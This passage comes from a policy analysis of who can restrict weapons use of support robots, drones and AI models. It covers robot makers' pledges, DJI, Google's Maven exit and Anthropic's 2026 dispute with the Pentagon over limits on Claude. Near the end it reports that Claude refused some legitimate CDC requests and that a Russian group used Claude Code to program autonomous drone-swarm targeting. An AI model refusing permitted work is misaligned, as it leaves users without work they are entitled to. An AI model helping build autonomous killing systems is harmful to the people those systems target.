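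Software updates would still take a lot of work to review. Six of the ten configurations use software to recognise targets. If engineers retrain it every month and each new version needs a review for each configuration, that adds 72 reviews a year. Reviewers would therefore spend very little time on payload swaps, which are the most visible changes, and nearly all of it on updates that nobody can see from outside.

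Reviewers could reduce that work by running each update through automatic tests and repeating the full review only if the software recognised new kinds of target, made noticeably more mistakes or was used in a very different area. Directive 3000.09 already calls for automated testing where feasible. Some dangerous changes would still get through, because these tests would examine only the software, not the complete weapon.

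Wood and Hamilton propose that governments place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review could run alongside development instead of starting when the product is finished. Engineers could then fix a problem before building several more versions on top of it. This should help with updates from large manufacturers. But companies could use the advisers at their own discretion, so a company in a hurry could ignore them. There would also be no adviser present when a brigade workshop bolted a gun to a carrier.

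For those workshops, a two-level rule seems more practical. A brigade commander with a legal adviser could approve a gun that a soldier fires, while the ministry would have to approve any software that selects targets. In an emergency, the brigade could use a new configuration at once, but permission would expire after perhaps 30 days unless someone with the right authority renewed it. Under this rule, someone would have had to decide after Kosovo whether to renew permission for the Predator's laser, whatever Air Combat Command wanted.

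Deciding what should count as a change of role is harder. Fitting the first weapon is the easiest trigger to recognise, but it can come late. If reviews started when a drone first helped to direct artillery, they would cover nearly every camera drone in Ukraine and overwhelm the reviewers. Adding a laser designator or software that nominates targets is probably a better trigger, because both are specific additions that someone has to install.

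An army under attack may reject even this much paperwork, and some commanders would surely ignore it. But recording a payload swap takes only a minute or two, and Ukrainian units already log their supply missions in Delta. The same system could record which payload each robot carried and who approved it. If someone put a grenade launcher on one of the Dutch-funded THeMIS robots, the Dutch government could ask to see the entry.

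## Can manufacturers and software suppliers prevent weapons use?

Armies rarely build the support robots they arm. The companies that build them can set conditions of sale, build limits into the machine or its software, or refuse to supply a customer, and they don't need a treaty or licensing office to do so. But a restriction only works if the seller can find out that a customer has ignored it, and if the customer loses something as a result.

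### Robot makers promise not to arm their robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their robots or software and added that "we will not support others to do so", according to Robot101's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). They also promised to take steps to stop customers from adding weapons, though ZME Science's *Major tech companies pledge against robot weaponization* says it is unclear how they would do this. They did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

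People were already arming such robots. The Robot Report mentions videos of some signatories' robots turned into weapons, and Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, complained of "makeshift efforts by individuals". That August, an exhibitor at a Russian arms fair had shown a robot dog with a rocket launcher on its back. Viewers soon recognised the robot as a Unitree model under a black cloth cover.

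This continued after the pledge, mostly with Unitree's robots. In 2023 US Marines in California tested an anti-tank rocket launcher on what appeared to be a Unitree robot dog. The next year an American company began selling one with a flamethrower, and Chinese soldiers took rifle-carrying robot dogs, which looked like Unitree's, to an exercise in Cambodia. Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. That may well be true, because almost anyone can buy its cheaper models online for a few thousand dollars at most.

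Boston Dynamics has more control over its customers. Its robot dog, Spot, cost about $75,000 when it went on general sale in 2020, and the terms of sale prohibit using it as a weapon. The company sells directly to businesses, so it knows who its customers are, and they depend on it for repairs. No army is widely known to have fielded an armed Spot since the pledge, but this may be as much because of the price as the terms.

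An army can also buy from a company that never signed a pledge against weapons use. Arms makers have fitted guns to robots from the American company Ghost Robotics. Its former chief executive, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch that the company sold only to the United States and its allies but would not dictate how those governments used the robots.

### DJI leaves two markets

In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using its drones. DJI replied that it could not switch off individual drones. It offered geofencing, software that keeps a drone from flying in a chosen area, but this would have grounded Ukraine's DJI drones as well. It would also have worked only on drones whose owners connected them to the internet.

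On 26 April DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want its drones used in combat. Both armies kept flying them, because volunteers and traders bought them in other countries. The suspension probably made the drones more expensive and left DJI knowing less about who was buying them.

DJI's technical limits did not last either. Russian programmers distribute modified software, known as 1001, that removes the drones' height limits and no-fly zones and hides the pilot's position. Software locks are hard to protect from an owner who has physical access to the drone and plenty of time.

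A robot maker could try a stricter lock, such as a payload connector that works only with approved equipment. This might stop a customer from running a gun on the robot's power and radio, but the customer could still attach a gun that has its own battery and radio.

### Google leaves Maven, then drops its pledge

Google supplied object-recognition tools to Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to label drone video, and said the tools were for non-offensive uses. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

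After Google withdrew from Maven, other companies took over the work and the project kept growing. As far as anyone can tell, the withdrawal did not change what the Pentagon got.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of uses of AI it would not pursue. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That July the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship between the military and these four companies as intimate, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

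The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google had written it alone, so it could drop it without anyone's consent.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was about contractual limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

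On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This clause prevents suppliers from prohibiting any use that the law permits. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them, Directive 3000.09, so the clause would let the military decide whether to use Claude in such weapons.

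Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

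The two limits did not restrict most strike functions. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and listed operational planning among Claude's military uses. Claude's reported role in Maven during the Iran war would not obviously have violated either limit, provided people chose the targets. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limits, they would have blocked only the last step from support to strike.

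### The Pentagon's response

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave further reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If they did suggest this, the objection is a serious practical one, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission.

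Michael also cited questions an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

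The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, so the argument was mostly about who should set the limits. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

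Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon might label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

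### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a sensitive system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reported.

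The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the law requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

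Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deceit and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

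### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

While the cases were under way, President Trump set terms for all suppliers of national security AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also can't materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

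As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance but creates no dedicated body or reporting duty to enforce the ban, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out.

The rule against disabling AI makes sense for soldiers, because a hacker who broke into a supplier could use the supplier's off switch. But it also removes a seller's strongest technical means of preventing weapons use. A manufacturer that sold the US military a self-driving supply robot could not keep the ability to shut it down remotely after someone added a gun. This rule would still allow the manufacturer to ban weapons in the contract, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy rules out such a ban for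 AI services.

### Who should set the limits?

The case for the government is that voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, while nobody elects a technology executive. If each supplier set its own prohibited uses, commanders might not know which tools they could use for a given mission. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank that supports the administration, stresses this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that it should control lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

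Suppliers can argue that they know how their products fail, and that an engineer who thinks a use is unsafe should be able to refuse the work. The law also permits many uses that legislators have not yet considered. But a company's judgement about safety may be wrong or change with its commercial interests.

The two principles are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere and the supplier can leave without punishment. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The principles are harder to reconcile if no other product is as good, or if the supplier could withdraw its product during a war.

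Congress could settle part of the dispute by writing limits that apply to every supplier. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill doesn't explain in detail. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable for the autonomous weapons they build, which the text agreed in the UN talks doesn't require. Liability would give suppliers a stronger reason to ask how customers intend to use their products.

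### What a seller can see after delivery

| Product | What the seller can see | What the seller can do | How a user can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot or drone | Little, unless it connects to the seller's servers or comes back for repair | Refuse parts, repairs and updates | Buy from a reseller, change the software or add a weapon with its own controls |
| Downloaded AI model | Nothing | Sue, if it can identify the user | Ignore the licence and retrain the model |
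| Hosted AI service | Requests, answers and account details | Block requests and close accounts | Hide the purpose, open new accounts or switch to another model |
| AI model on a military's own systems | Only what the military shares | Rely on the contract, or withhold the next version | Breach the contract without telling the seller |

Downloaded models are the hardest to control. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool on Llama, whose licence prohibited military use. Meta, the American company that developed Llama, called this unauthorised but couldn't take the copy back. Days later it allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. A developer's decision to stop work also makes little difference. Joseph Redmon, who created the popular object detector YOLO, gave up computer vision research in 2020, partly because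 of its military uses, but other developers kept releasing new versions of YOLO.

A hosted service gives the seller much more control. In February 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. A satellite operator can tell roughly where a terminal is and how fast it is moving, which may be enough to suspect it is on a drone. But Ukrainian crews still use Starlink for armed robots, so the limits were partial or temporary.

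Claude on the Pentagon's systems was closer to a downloaded model, because Anthropic couldn't read the military's requests. The California court described Anthropic's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Training can still make the model refuse some requests that the seller can't see, but these refusals can also affect legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

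Anthropic could see more of what some Russian drone developers were doing. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), a Russian group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of FPV attack drones. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes software meant to select targets and detonate without a human in the loop. Basu (2026) adds in *Anthropic report* that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces.

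These are cases Anthropic caught and chose to publish. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how many similar projects the company missed. Even in the Russian case, the tool had been saving its results directly into the group's project files, so the developers probably kept whatever they had finished, and they could continue with a model they had downloaded.
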